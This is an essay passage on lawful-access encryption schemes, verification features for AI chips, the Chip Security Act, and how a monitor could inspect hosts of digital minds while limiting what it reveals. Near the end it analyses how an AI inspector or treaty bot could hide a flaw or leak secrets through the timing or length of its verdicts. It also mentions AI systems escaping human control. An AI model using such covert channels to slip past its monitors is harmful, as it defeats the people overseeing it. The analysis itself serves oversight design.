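Ordinary encryption avoids this problem by using longer keys than it needs at first. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) recommended at least 75 bits for current data and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. The extra 15 bits make a search 32,768 times as long. Partial escrow can't include such a margin, because it would make police searches longer from the start. A search that the police can afford today will probably be cheap for many other people in 20 years.

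The price can also fall suddenly. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, depends on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of its inventors, estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994 using some 1,600 computers. Anyone who had relied on the 1977 estimate to keep access expensive would have made it far too cheap. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose to 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). These bit lengths aren't comparable with the 40 bits in the table, because factoring is much quicker than trying every key.

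In 2018 Varia and Charles Wright proposed a more careful version called "crypto crumple zones", after the parts of a car that give way in a crash to protect the passengers. Each message's temporary key contains a puzzle that a powerful computer can solve. A government must first solve a very hard entry puzzle, at a cost of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and then spend between $1,000 and $1 million on each message. Wright and Varia based part of the puzzle on the calculations Bitcoin miners perform, so they could estimate the cost of solving it from real markets. According to GCN (2018), Varia suggested introducing a new entry puzzle every year or two.

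Reading a million messages at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion on top of the entry price. That would deter most governments from reading everyone's messages, and the entry price alone would exclude ordinary criminals. But if computing became 300 times cheaper, as in the table, reading a million messages would cost about $3.3 million.

Even at the intended price, the scheme can't distinguish between governments. A foreign intelligence service could pay as easily as the local police, and neither would need a warrant or leave a trace. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) adds that police are unlikely to accept prohibitive costs in legitimate investigations. Investigating a suspect who sent 5,000 relevant messages would cost at least $5 million. Wright told GCN that technology companies would probably oppose a law requiring the scheme.

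An older idea limits access by chance instead of money, giving police a fixed probability of being able to read each message. Wagner and colleagues object that police would learn something about a large share of conversations without getting the full record of any suspect. If police could read one message in 100, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of reading at least one in a conversation of 200.

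### Holding the phone and waiting

The police can't seize a million phones without anyone noticing. The computer scientist Stefan Savage built a design around this fact. As Savage (2018), in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk*, proposed, it would work roughly like this:

1. When the owner sets a passcode, the phone saves a copy in a component that the rest of the phone can write to but can't read.
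2. Police with a warrant seize the phone and have to keep it for an extended period, perhaps several days, before the access will work.
3. The manufacturer checks their legal authority and issues an authorisation for that phone only.
4. The phone releases the passcode. It also displays a notice when it starts up, so the owner will know about the search if they get the phone back.

Encryption itself doesn't have to change, and nobody has to store millions of passcodes in one place. A thief who stole the manufacturer's secret would still need the phone. The waiting period stops a spy from opening a phone while its owner is at dinner. But only the need to seize each phone limits the number of searches, because 10,000 seized phones can go through the waiting period at the same time.

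Ozzie proposed a similar scheme with no waiting period. Once unlocked, the phone would permanently disable itself, which would preserve the evidence and alert the owner. When he presented it at Columbia University in January 2018, Eran Tromer, a cryptographer in the audience, found an attack. A criminal steals an executive's phone, builds a fake that shows the executive's unlocking code, and lets the police seize the fake. The police get a proper warrant, obtain the key from the manufacturer and enter it. The fake sends the key to the criminal, who uses it to open the executive's phone. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Op-ed*, report that Ozzie thought the flaw was fixable. Monteiro adds that Savage outlined possible remedies but did not work them into a complete design.

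Tromer's attack works even if the police, the judge and the manufacturer are all honest. Requiring police to have physical possession of a phone limits abuse only if that phone can be verified as the one named in the warrant.

Bellovin and colleagues objected more broadly that the manufacturer would use its secret thousands of times a year, on behalf of 15,000 American police agencies, and that nobody knew how to do this securely. Savage's answer was to require several employees for each use and to keep records that an auditor could check. Varia suggested opening phones only as often as companies issue software updates. If that is once a month, the manufacturer uses its secret only 12 times a year, but police may have to wait up to a month. The wait seems worthwhile when police want evidence against someone already in custody, but not when they are trying to find a kidnapped child.

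No phone maker is known to have built Savage's design. Police instead use commercial tools that exploit flaws in phones. In 2018 a company called Grayshift sold one for $15,000 that could open 300 phones, or $50 per phone. Monteiro cites a report that more than 2,000 American agencies had bought such tools. The tools generally require the phone itself, which limits abuse, but there is no waiting period and no manufacturer checks the warrant. Thieves also target the tools. In 2017 somebody took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, which makes them.

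Possession does little for messages in transit, which police usually want to intercept without the suspect knowing.

### Access that leaves a public record

Someone who steals an escrow key can use it without anyone noticing. Green and colleagues designed a system in which decryption is mathematically impossible until a record of it is public. Kaptchuk says in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics should make even a master key unusable without an audit trail.

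In the simpler version, a judge first approves a warrant. The police post an encrypted form of it on a public ledger (a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change), along with any facts the law requires them to disclose, such as the total number of targets. Every phone checks the ledger before it sends a message. It encrypts the message once for the recipient and once for the police, but the police can open their copy only if a posted warrant covers that message. The system can also reject any warrant that breaks a general rule, such as a limit on the number of targets.

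This design works only for messages sent after the police have posted the warrant. Police often want older messages, since they may not have a suspect until after a crime. To give access to those, Green and colleagues need a form of encryption that anyone can unlock by proving that a valid warrant exists and is public. They show that any such system for past messages would need something similar, and that a general-purpose version of this encryption is unlikely to exist. They conclude that surveillance of past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

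*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) proposes another public log. Each entry can target only one device, so anyone can count the devices under surveillance. An oversight board checks that every entry has a genuine warrant for a named suspect.

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a system that makes police visit members of the public, which is harder to ignore than a log. Each phone regularly picks, say, 18 other phones at random and keeps its choice secret. To open a seized phone, police take its encrypted list to a group of custodians, such as courts, universities and civil rights groups. If the custodians approve, they reveal which 18 phones are on the list. The police must then find at least 12 of them and get a digital signature from each. The owners learn that police are opening somebody's phone, but they don't judge the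 case or unlock their own phones.

Opening a million phones this way would take at least 12 million visits. If each took two hours of an officer's time, the visits would occupy more than 13,000 officers for a year. Bribery or hacking wouldn't help much. An attacker who secretly controlled 15 per cent of all phones would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of controlling 12 of the 18. With 35 per cent, the chance would still be under 1 per cent.

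The design has an exception for phones that stop taking part. If an owner keeps using a phone for about six months without an update, the custodians' approval alone could be enough to open it. This exception discourages owners from opting out, but an authority able to block a phone's updates might exploit it. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler also fear that if people disliked the visits, politicians might abolish the visits instead of opening fewer phones.

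A public record also has to protect legitimate investigations, since suspects can read it. Wagner and colleagues propose publishing general activity immediately and the details later. The delay is reasonable, but until the details are published, the public can see how many requests there are without being able to tell whether they are justified.

### What cryptography can't guarantee

These systems can prove that a judge signed a warrant, but not that the judge made a good decision. The police may have misled the judge, or the judge may be corrupt. In the San Bernardino case, the court could not check the FBI's claim that it had no other way into the phone.

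Trustees also need to be independent. If one government can dismiss or imprison all nine trustees, a five-of-nine scheme protects people little better than a single official would. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler's system requires only one honest custodian, but they accept that it wouldn't suit an authoritarian country, where the government could pressure every custodian. Spreading the trustees across several countries would help, although a hostile government could then refuse, for political reasons, to cooperate in a murder case.

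Both Savage's design and *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* rely on the device to enforce the rules, so they need a tamper-resistant chip and a manufacturer that doesn't sabotage it. A software update could remove a safeguard, and a government could order that update in secret. A legislature could also lower the threshold or the price. A public log is of little use unless someone reads it and has the power to stop the abuse it reveals.

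Green and colleagues point out that criminals could avoid all four brakes by first encrypting their messages with separate software. The designs would then limit surveillance of ordinary people, but the police still could not read the most careful suspects' messages.

Some critics think such research is harmful in itself, because politicians can cite an unfinished idea as proof that safe access is possible. A senior American official cited Ozzie's plan in a speech soon after it became known. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, who oppose laws requiring access, reply that governments may act anyway and that better designs help people argue against bad ones. Monteiro argues that a right to privacy should bear on even a perfectly secure system, because it would be imposed on everyone, including people nobody suspects.

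According to Monteiro, researchers on different sides of the debate agree that no proposal is ready for the billions of phones in use. In 2018 Varia reached a similar conclusion but thought that several designs together might be strong enough. Combining them makes sense because their weaknesses differ. For example, a thief who deceived five trustees would still have to leave a public record. *SEEK* (2026) proposes letting police search particular encrypted messages for keywords while preventing them from searching everyone's.

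### Which brakes would work on a mind host?

A threshold scheme would be the easiest to add. A chip could keep its inspection hook closed until, say, five of nine trustees had signed a request naming a particular digital mind. The trustees could include courts, advocates for digital minds and bodies in other countries. Some proposals for AI chips would similarly let only a quorum of states change a chip's rules. The trustees should approve each inspection separately and never hand over a reusable key, since an inspector could use one to return at any time.

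A chip could also require a public record before every inspection. The record could give the number of minds inspected without naming them, so a kidnapper wouldn't learn that inspectors were coming. This would expose mass inspection, but one improper search would be hard to spot if routine welfare checks produced a million entries a year. In the system for messages, a warrant posted today wouldn't open yesterday's messages. The same limit would protect a digital mind less, because the mind carries its memories with it, and an inspector who read its present state could learn about its whole life.

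The random visits in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* would not work well for computers that run digital minds, because a few companies might own most of those computers. If one company owned half of them and 18 were chosen at random, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that it owned at least 12 of the 18 and could supply all the required signatures itself.

Requiring physical access to the computer would partly limit abuse. If the access mechanism worked only through a socket inside the building, a foreign spy couldn't use it to read minds remotely. But seizing one phone usually exposes one owner, whereas a single computer might run 1,000 minds, so the chip would need a separate authorisation for each mind. Inspectors also couldn't simply take the computer away, because cutting its power would stop every mind on it. Ozzie's self-disabling phone would be a terrible model, because a computer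 that disabled itself would stop them too.

The waiting period would work badly for computers that run digital minds. A three-day delay in searching a phone protects its owner and slows the police somewhat. In the same three days, a tortured mind running at ten times normal speed would experience another 30 days of suffering. Inspectors would need an exception for emergencies, and an official who wanted to abuse the access would claim an emergency.

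Making access deliberately expensive is the safeguard least suited to digital minds. Welfare inspections might have to be frequent, and a high price would discourage inspections that the minds needed. The organisations with the most reason to break in might also own the huge data centres needed to solve the puzzles. The protection would also weaken while the mind was still alive. A message from 2026 may not matter to anyone in 2056, but a stolen copy of a digital mind could still suffer if somebody unlocked it then. The method might be useful for a mind host's old activity logs, but it shouldn't be relied on to protect the minds themselves. Wright and Varia's *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* shows how a company could protect stored network records this way.

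## What inspection features are proposed for AI chips?

Researchers have proposed several features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that would let an outsider check or control what an AI chip does. The proposals are meant to catch smugglers, limit misuse of AI and let rival countries check each other's promises. None was written to deal with digital minds.

Chips are a convenient place for such checks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and software, but a chip is a physical object and few companies can make advanced ones. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced. Rules for those chips would leave out nearly every other computer, including any home computer that could run a single digital mind.

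### Statements that a chip signs

Most of the proposals depend on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or activity. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and keeps a list of the matching public keys. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip adds the facts the inspector asked for, such as a hash of its software, and signs the whole message. The inspector then checks the signature against the public key. Including the random number prevents the chip from reusing an old answer.

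An inspector learns only what the chip's attestation contains. A basic attestation identifies the chip, and one that includes a hash of the running program could confirm that the computer is running the program named on its licence.

A signature proves which key signed a statement, not that the statement is true. Someone who tampers with a chip or steals its key can falsify its reports, which is a problem for every mechanism that relies on attestation. O'Gara and colleagues think chips may need to resist attackers with the resources of a state, and they treat this as an open research problem.

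### Measuring distance by delay

One proposed feature would let officials check a chip's location, for example if they suspect that a chip exported to Malaysia is now in China. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, would send the chip a signal and time its signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip is fairly near. Satellite positioning would not help much. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

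Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres if the whole route is fibre. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

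A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network might delay the reply from a chip in the next street. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, including Shenzhen. Using several landmark servers would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance implied by each server's reply time.

This kind of location check gives a rough location without exposing any data on the chip, but it doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The American government has separate rules for remote access, which Nvidia plans to apply to servers worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A location check could reveal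 that an owner had moved a mind host to a country with no protection for digital minds, but not whether any minds were on it.

Researchers disagree about how useful the checks would be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that a version needing only new software seemed feasible and relatively cheap. The Tech Policy Press article calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, falls between the two. It favors a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that the shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. CSET's position seems the most sensible, because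 it treats an odd reading as a reason to send an inspector rather than as proof on its own.

### Counting computation

A meter built into a chip would count the operations the chip performs and cryptographically sign the total. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers had to count the operations themselves, and a meter would let others check their count.

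Chips could also combine their readings so that the regulator learns less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that groups of chips privately add up their counts and sign one joint statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. The regulator would learn whether the developer kept to the limit without seeing the exact figure.

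More detailed readings would expose more of an owner's business. A rival who saw a company's computing use jump one week could guess that the company had started training a large model.

### A ceiling on copies

Inspectors could use a meter that counts a data centre's operations to calculate the maximum number of digital minds it ran, without seeing what it was computing. Suppose one mind needs at least 10¹⁵ operations for each second of its own experience (an illustrative figure, since nobody knows the real one). A day has 86,400 seconds, so a mind that runs all day at normal speed needs at least 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the meter records 8.64 × 10²³ operations that day, the data centre can't have run more than 10,000 such minds.

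The ceiling on the number of minds depends on how fast they run. The same total computation would support 1,000 minds at ten times normal speed, or 100,000 at a tenth of it. If Bostrom and Shulman are right about speed, a meter therefore limits the total amount of experience more reliably than it limits the number of minds. This makes it more useful to an authority worried about suffering than to one worried about elections, because a party could create 100,000 slow voters with the computation that 10,000 normal ones would use. Enforcing a cap on copies would also require a legal minimum speed, which a meter that reported only totals couldn't check.

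The ceiling is only the maximum number of copies that could have run. A data centre that spent the day rendering films could produce the same reading without running any minds. If the legal cap is 100 copies, a ceiling of 80 shows that the owner complied, but a ceiling of 10,000, which would probably be normal for a large data centre, doesn't show whether the owner complied. The regulator could lower the ceiling by limiting computation, but this would also restrict other uses, such as film rendering.

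The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the minimum computation one mind needs. Better software would lower that minimum, and the regulator might not know. If somebody learned to run a mind with a tenth of the computation, an owner whose official ceiling was 80 minds could run 800.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence gives an authority control over a chip, whereas meters and location checks only provide information. The authority signs a licence that lets a particular chip run for a fixed time or perform a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down and stops when the licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. The licence could be required for everything a chip does or only for computations above a certain size.

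The authority can stop a computation by not renewing the chip's licence, and it need not learn anything about the computation to do so. A company training an AI model loses time and money if a renewal is late, but on a mind host a late renewal would stop every mind on the chip, including any victim the authority wanted to protect. The minds might survive if the computer saved them first. A law on mind hosts would have to require this, because a clerical error could otherwise kill thousands of minds.

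### The guarantee processor

In a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and colleagues propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" that would combine all these functions. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data going in and out and could see part of the AI chip's internal state. This processor could encrypt the data, sign statements about it, or block computations that broke a rule.

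Different parties could control the rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states that would have to agree to any change, much as a threshold scheme requires several trustees. The guarantee processor might need a software update every three months, and it would stop the AI chip if the owner failed to install one. The design would be open source, so anyone could study it.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions might have weaker security and simpler rules. They expect it to govern only the most advanced AI. Their examples involve terrorists, AI systems that escape human control, and military rivalry.

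One suggested rule could protect digital minds from kidnapping. It would require a model to be encrypted before leaving the enclosure, so that only approved devices could decrypt it. If the model was a mind, someone who stole the file couldn't run it. But whoever set the rule would also decide where the mind could go, and a mind with a cruel owner might be unable to leave without the owner's permission.

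The enclosure's defence against tampering has the same drawback as Ozzie's self-disabling phone. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe the secret data on both chips and could permanently disable the AI chip. Rescuers who forced it open might therefore kill the digital mind they were trying to save.

| Feature | What the authority would learn | What it could do to a digital mind |
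|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which chip this is and, if asked, which software it runs | Nothing directly |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Nothing directly |
| Meter | How much computation took place, and so a ceiling on copies | Nothing directly |
| Expiring licence | Who applied for the licence | Stop it |
| Guarantee processor | Whatever the rules allow, up to all the data entering or leaving the chip | Confine it, stop it and possibly read it |

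### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on features that verify a chip's location, and the immediate reason is smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. An expert told AI Frontiers that export officials had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first sale.

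Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties later introduced on 15 May 2025, was narrower. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require companies to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft excluded consumer hardware and left more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study.

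The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A "chip security mechanism" could be software, hardware or a physical measure, and any one of about four options would be enough, including delay checks and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose, and would have up to a year after the act became law to require a mechanism that reliably showed whether someone had illegally diverted an exported chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Under this text the department could settle for audits and leave the chips unchanged, although people often describe the bill as a tracking mandate.

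Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The criticism is fair, because a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. An owner hiding a digital mind could prepare even more easily, because a file is easier to move than a rack of chips.

The act is meant to become law as part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 supporters moved to add three export-control measures to the bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

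On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that there were three bills and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. The Chip Security Act was one of three bills under consideration in November, so it is probably included. But Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and the wording may differ from the March version.

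### Nvidia, Beijing and kill switches

The bill had already caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. It published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

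Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, denies that the company's chips contain any of these features. It argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would destroy trust in American technology, and it cites the Clipper chip as proof. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Nvidia does support software that monitors chips, as long as the customer knows about it and agrees.

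The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, replied that the bill bars kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker, and only prevents anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. CSIS describes a stronger restriction in the 2025 draft, under which the government could not require any feature that disabled a chip without due process. Even that would allow a feature that disabled chips with due process. But the Center for AI Safety is right that much of Nvidia's statement is about something the bill doesn't require.

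### What Nvidia said in private

Chip companies also argue that location checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster says Nvidia told him something different. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he recalled that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster wants his bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by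 itself.

Other evidence supports him, though. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that on 30 November, 18 days after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

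A location check therefore appears feasible. It remains unclear whether one would catch a determined smuggler, because a company that agrees to run Nvidia's software is not trying to defeat it. The new requirement also weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in its statement between hardware controls and optional software. A foreign neocloud will know about the software, but it can't refuse it and remain in good standing with Nvidia.

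### How well does the Clipper comparison fit?

Nvidia is slightly misleading when it says researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The flaw Blaze found threatened the government's access and did not help outsiders listen to calls. This flaw may be more relevant to AI chips than the one Nvidia describes, because a location check or meter also has to work even if the device's owner tries to defeat it.

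A location check has little in common with Clipper as a security risk. Clipper's escrow agents held keys that could decrypt private calls, whereas the operator of a landmark server would hold nothing that could decrypt a customer's data. A thief could still learn where the chips were, which might interest a spy or a saboteur. The two are more alike commercially. Clipper gave foreign customers a reason to buy their phones elsewhere, and Beijing complained about the H20 before the United States had required any tracking.

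How intrusive a meter would be depends on how often it reports and in how much detail. A daily total for a whole data centre would be enough to calculate the maximum number of copies of a digital mind that could be running there. A second-by-second record of every chip's activity would reveal much more about the owner's work, though it would not give access to the data itself.

Clipper is a good comparison for a guarantee processor that reads workloads, and if anything it understates the danger. One of Clipper's unit keys would let someone listen to a single phone, while control of the guarantee processors' software would let someone make them send out the data they handle or shut down the chips. Petrie and colleagues' open design and shared control would improve on a secret cipher whose keys were all held by one government. But owners would have to keep installing updates, so the power to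 approve an update would be worth more to a thief than Clipper's whole database of keys. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is convincing, and its parking brake comparison fairly describes an expiring licence.

Nvidia could also reasonably worry that a location check would lead to more intrusive controls. Foster's first plan included stopping unlicensed chips, and the 2025 draft called for a study of more invasive measures. As with Apple's scanner, a government could later ask for a software update that expanded the check, here to meter computation or enforce licences. A check fixed permanently in hardware would be much harder to extend, but any flaws in it would also be much harder to repair.

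## Could an inspector examine a mind host without exposing the minds in it?

A meter or a location check can't detect that a digital mind is being tortured, and a chip that reads everything could expose every mind it runs. To avoid that exposure, Bostrom and Shulman suggest making the inspector a digital mind with full access to the computer. It would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code might be public so that anyone, including the owner and the government, could check how it worked.

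They cite two earlier works for the idea. One is *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, about a future in which brain emulations soon outnumber biological humans. The other is Shulman's own *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), where he was thinking about treaties, not welfare. He imagined two states that distrust each other and want to check that neither is developing dangerous technology. Joint monitoring teams would include copies of minds loyal to each side, and any member could alert the world to a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code in. The states would regularly restore the monitors to an earlier saved state, so that neither side could use what the monitors had seen to plan an attack.

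An officer who searches a bag by hand sees everything in it, whereas a perfectly accurate sniffer dog would reveal only whether it held explosives. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, uses this comparison to argue that security and privacy need not always conflict. He also describes a system designed to catch tax fraud in Estonia by comparing companies' declared sales and purchases without exposing their records, though Estonia never adopted it. Such fraud is much easier to define for a computer than cruelty to digital minds, because sales figures come in a standard form and either match or don't.

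### From agreed code to erased memory

An inspection might go like this:

1. Everyone with a stake agrees on the inspector's code, including the question it will answer. They have to trust that nobody has hidden a flaw in it.
2. A chip proves by attestation that it is running this code. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its signing key.
3. The inspector gets permission to read the whole computer but not to change it. The authorities have to trust that the owner has connected it to the real machine, and to all of it.
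4. The inspector releases a short verdict in a fixed form. The minds and their owner have to trust that nothing else gets out with it.
5. The chip erases the rest. Everyone has to trust that nobody has kept a copy.

Publishing the code protects people less when the program is a mind, because much of the mind might consist of billions of numbers learned in training, which nobody can check line by line. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that would enforce agreements between rivals. If two rivals build one together, the more skilled side may slip in a weakness that the other can't detect. The less skilled side could build it instead and let the other check it, but might not be able to build one that works. With mind hosts, the less skilled side might be a charity that speaks for the minds. Shulman suggests exhaustively testing copies of a monitor, by staging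 situations to see what they do and by observing their software directly. That would help, but a hidden weakness might appear only in a situation nobody thought to stage.

Public code would also let a cruel owner run the inspector on his own computer, trying one disguise after another until one got a clean verdict. If one disguise in 1,000 worked, he could find it in private before the real inspection. The authorities could keep part of the inspector secret to prevent this, but then the public would have to take that part on trust.

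The owner could also connect the inspector to a computer full of contented minds and keep his victims on another, much as a criminal could hand police a fake phone under Ozzie's scheme. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a mind could in principle run while an inspector with full access saw only encrypted data. Garfinkel estimated, very roughly, that computing this way was a billion times less efficient than normal. At that rate, a computer that could otherwise run a mind at normal speed would need nearly 32 years to give it one second of experience. But the method had already become much more efficient since the first such scheme in 2009, so inspectors can't rely on it staying impractical.

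Erasure is hard to prove, because someone can show that they have a file but not that they have no other copy. Some AI services already promise erasure. *The future of Siri* describes systems that are supposed to wipe a user's data from the server as soon as the AI has finished with it, leaving the only copy on the user's phone. According to the essay, this is convincing only if the AI does nothing beyond producing its answer. But an inspector's answer would have further consequences, since the police should respond to a report of torture.

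It would also destroy the evidence. An owner who was wrongly accused couldn't find out what the inspector had seen, and a court would be unwise to convict anyone on an unexplained "yes". One solution would be to erase everything after a "no" but keep an encrypted record after a "yes", which several trustees could open together for a trial or an appeal. Most minds would keep their privacy if most verdicts were "no", but the records would still contain the thoughts of victims and of any innocent mind that set off a false alarm.

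### How much can a yes or no reveal?

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. If each verdict has *b* bits, the verdicts from *n* inspections can together reveal at most *b* × *n* bits. One yes-or-no verdict a day therefore reveals at most 365 bits in a year.

This is a strong defence against stealing a copy of a mind. If a mind takes up 10¹⁵ bits (an illustrative figure), copying it at one bit per second would take about 32 million years. Short secrets are much less safe. An official who could choose a new yes-or-no question each day could ask about each bit of a mind's encryption key in turn, and have a 128-bit key in just over four months. Finding out which of a million people a mind had been talking to would take only 20 questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) possibilities.

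If the inspector always asks whether anyone is torturing a mind, the answers reveal far less, because an expected answer carries little information. If one inspection in 1,000 finds torture, each answer carries about 0.011 bits on average, so a year of daily inspections reveals about four bits instead of 365. All of that information is about torture, not anyone's keys or friends.

Who gets to choose the questions therefore matters as much as the size of the answer. Even a one-bit answer can do great harm if it reveals whether a mind plans to vote against the government. Garfinkel warns that surveillance that protects privacy would help a state enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones. Shulman points out that a government could copy minds to provide one monitor for every resident, and could use these monitors to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

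The simplest precaution is to write the question into the agreed code, so that officials who want to use the inspector for a new purpose have to reopen the agreement. The limit on inspections should also apply to all agencies combined. If ten agencies each got one bit a day, they could pool their answers and recover the 128-bit key in 13 days.

Verdicts also need a fixed form and a fixed time of release. A written report of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has room for 62 keys of 128 bits. Even a plain "no" can carry a hidden message if the inspector can choose when to send it, and a choice among 1,024 distinguishable moments could carry ten bits. These limits don't cover what happens after a "yes", when human investigators might open the computer and see far more than the verdict revealed.

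### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves

Two existing tools could do part of the inspector's job. One, the zero-knowledge proof, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Garfinkel's example, Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls, say 12, without telling him the number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket, say 30, and announces that adding either cup will make 42. Bob picks a cup at random, Alice pours it in, and they count 42 balls. Bob doesn't know how many balls the bucket held at first, so he can't work out how many were in the cup.

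If the cups held different numbers, Alice's announcement could be right for only one of them, so she would have at most an even chance of passing the test. They repeat the test with a new secret number in the bucket each time. After 20 rounds, a cheat's chance of passing them all is less than one in a million.

Cryptographers have similar proofs for mathematical statements. The owner of a mind host could use one to show that a signed activity log lists fewer than 100 copies of a mind, without revealing the exact number or what the copies were doing. Garfinkel describes another physical version, from a 2014 paper in *Nature* that showed how inspectors could verify that a country was disposing of a genuine nuclear warhead without learning its design. He also describes a scheme in which an agency proves that it is using an algorithm approved by an auditor, without revealing the details. Advocates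 for digital minds could demand such a proof from the inspectors.

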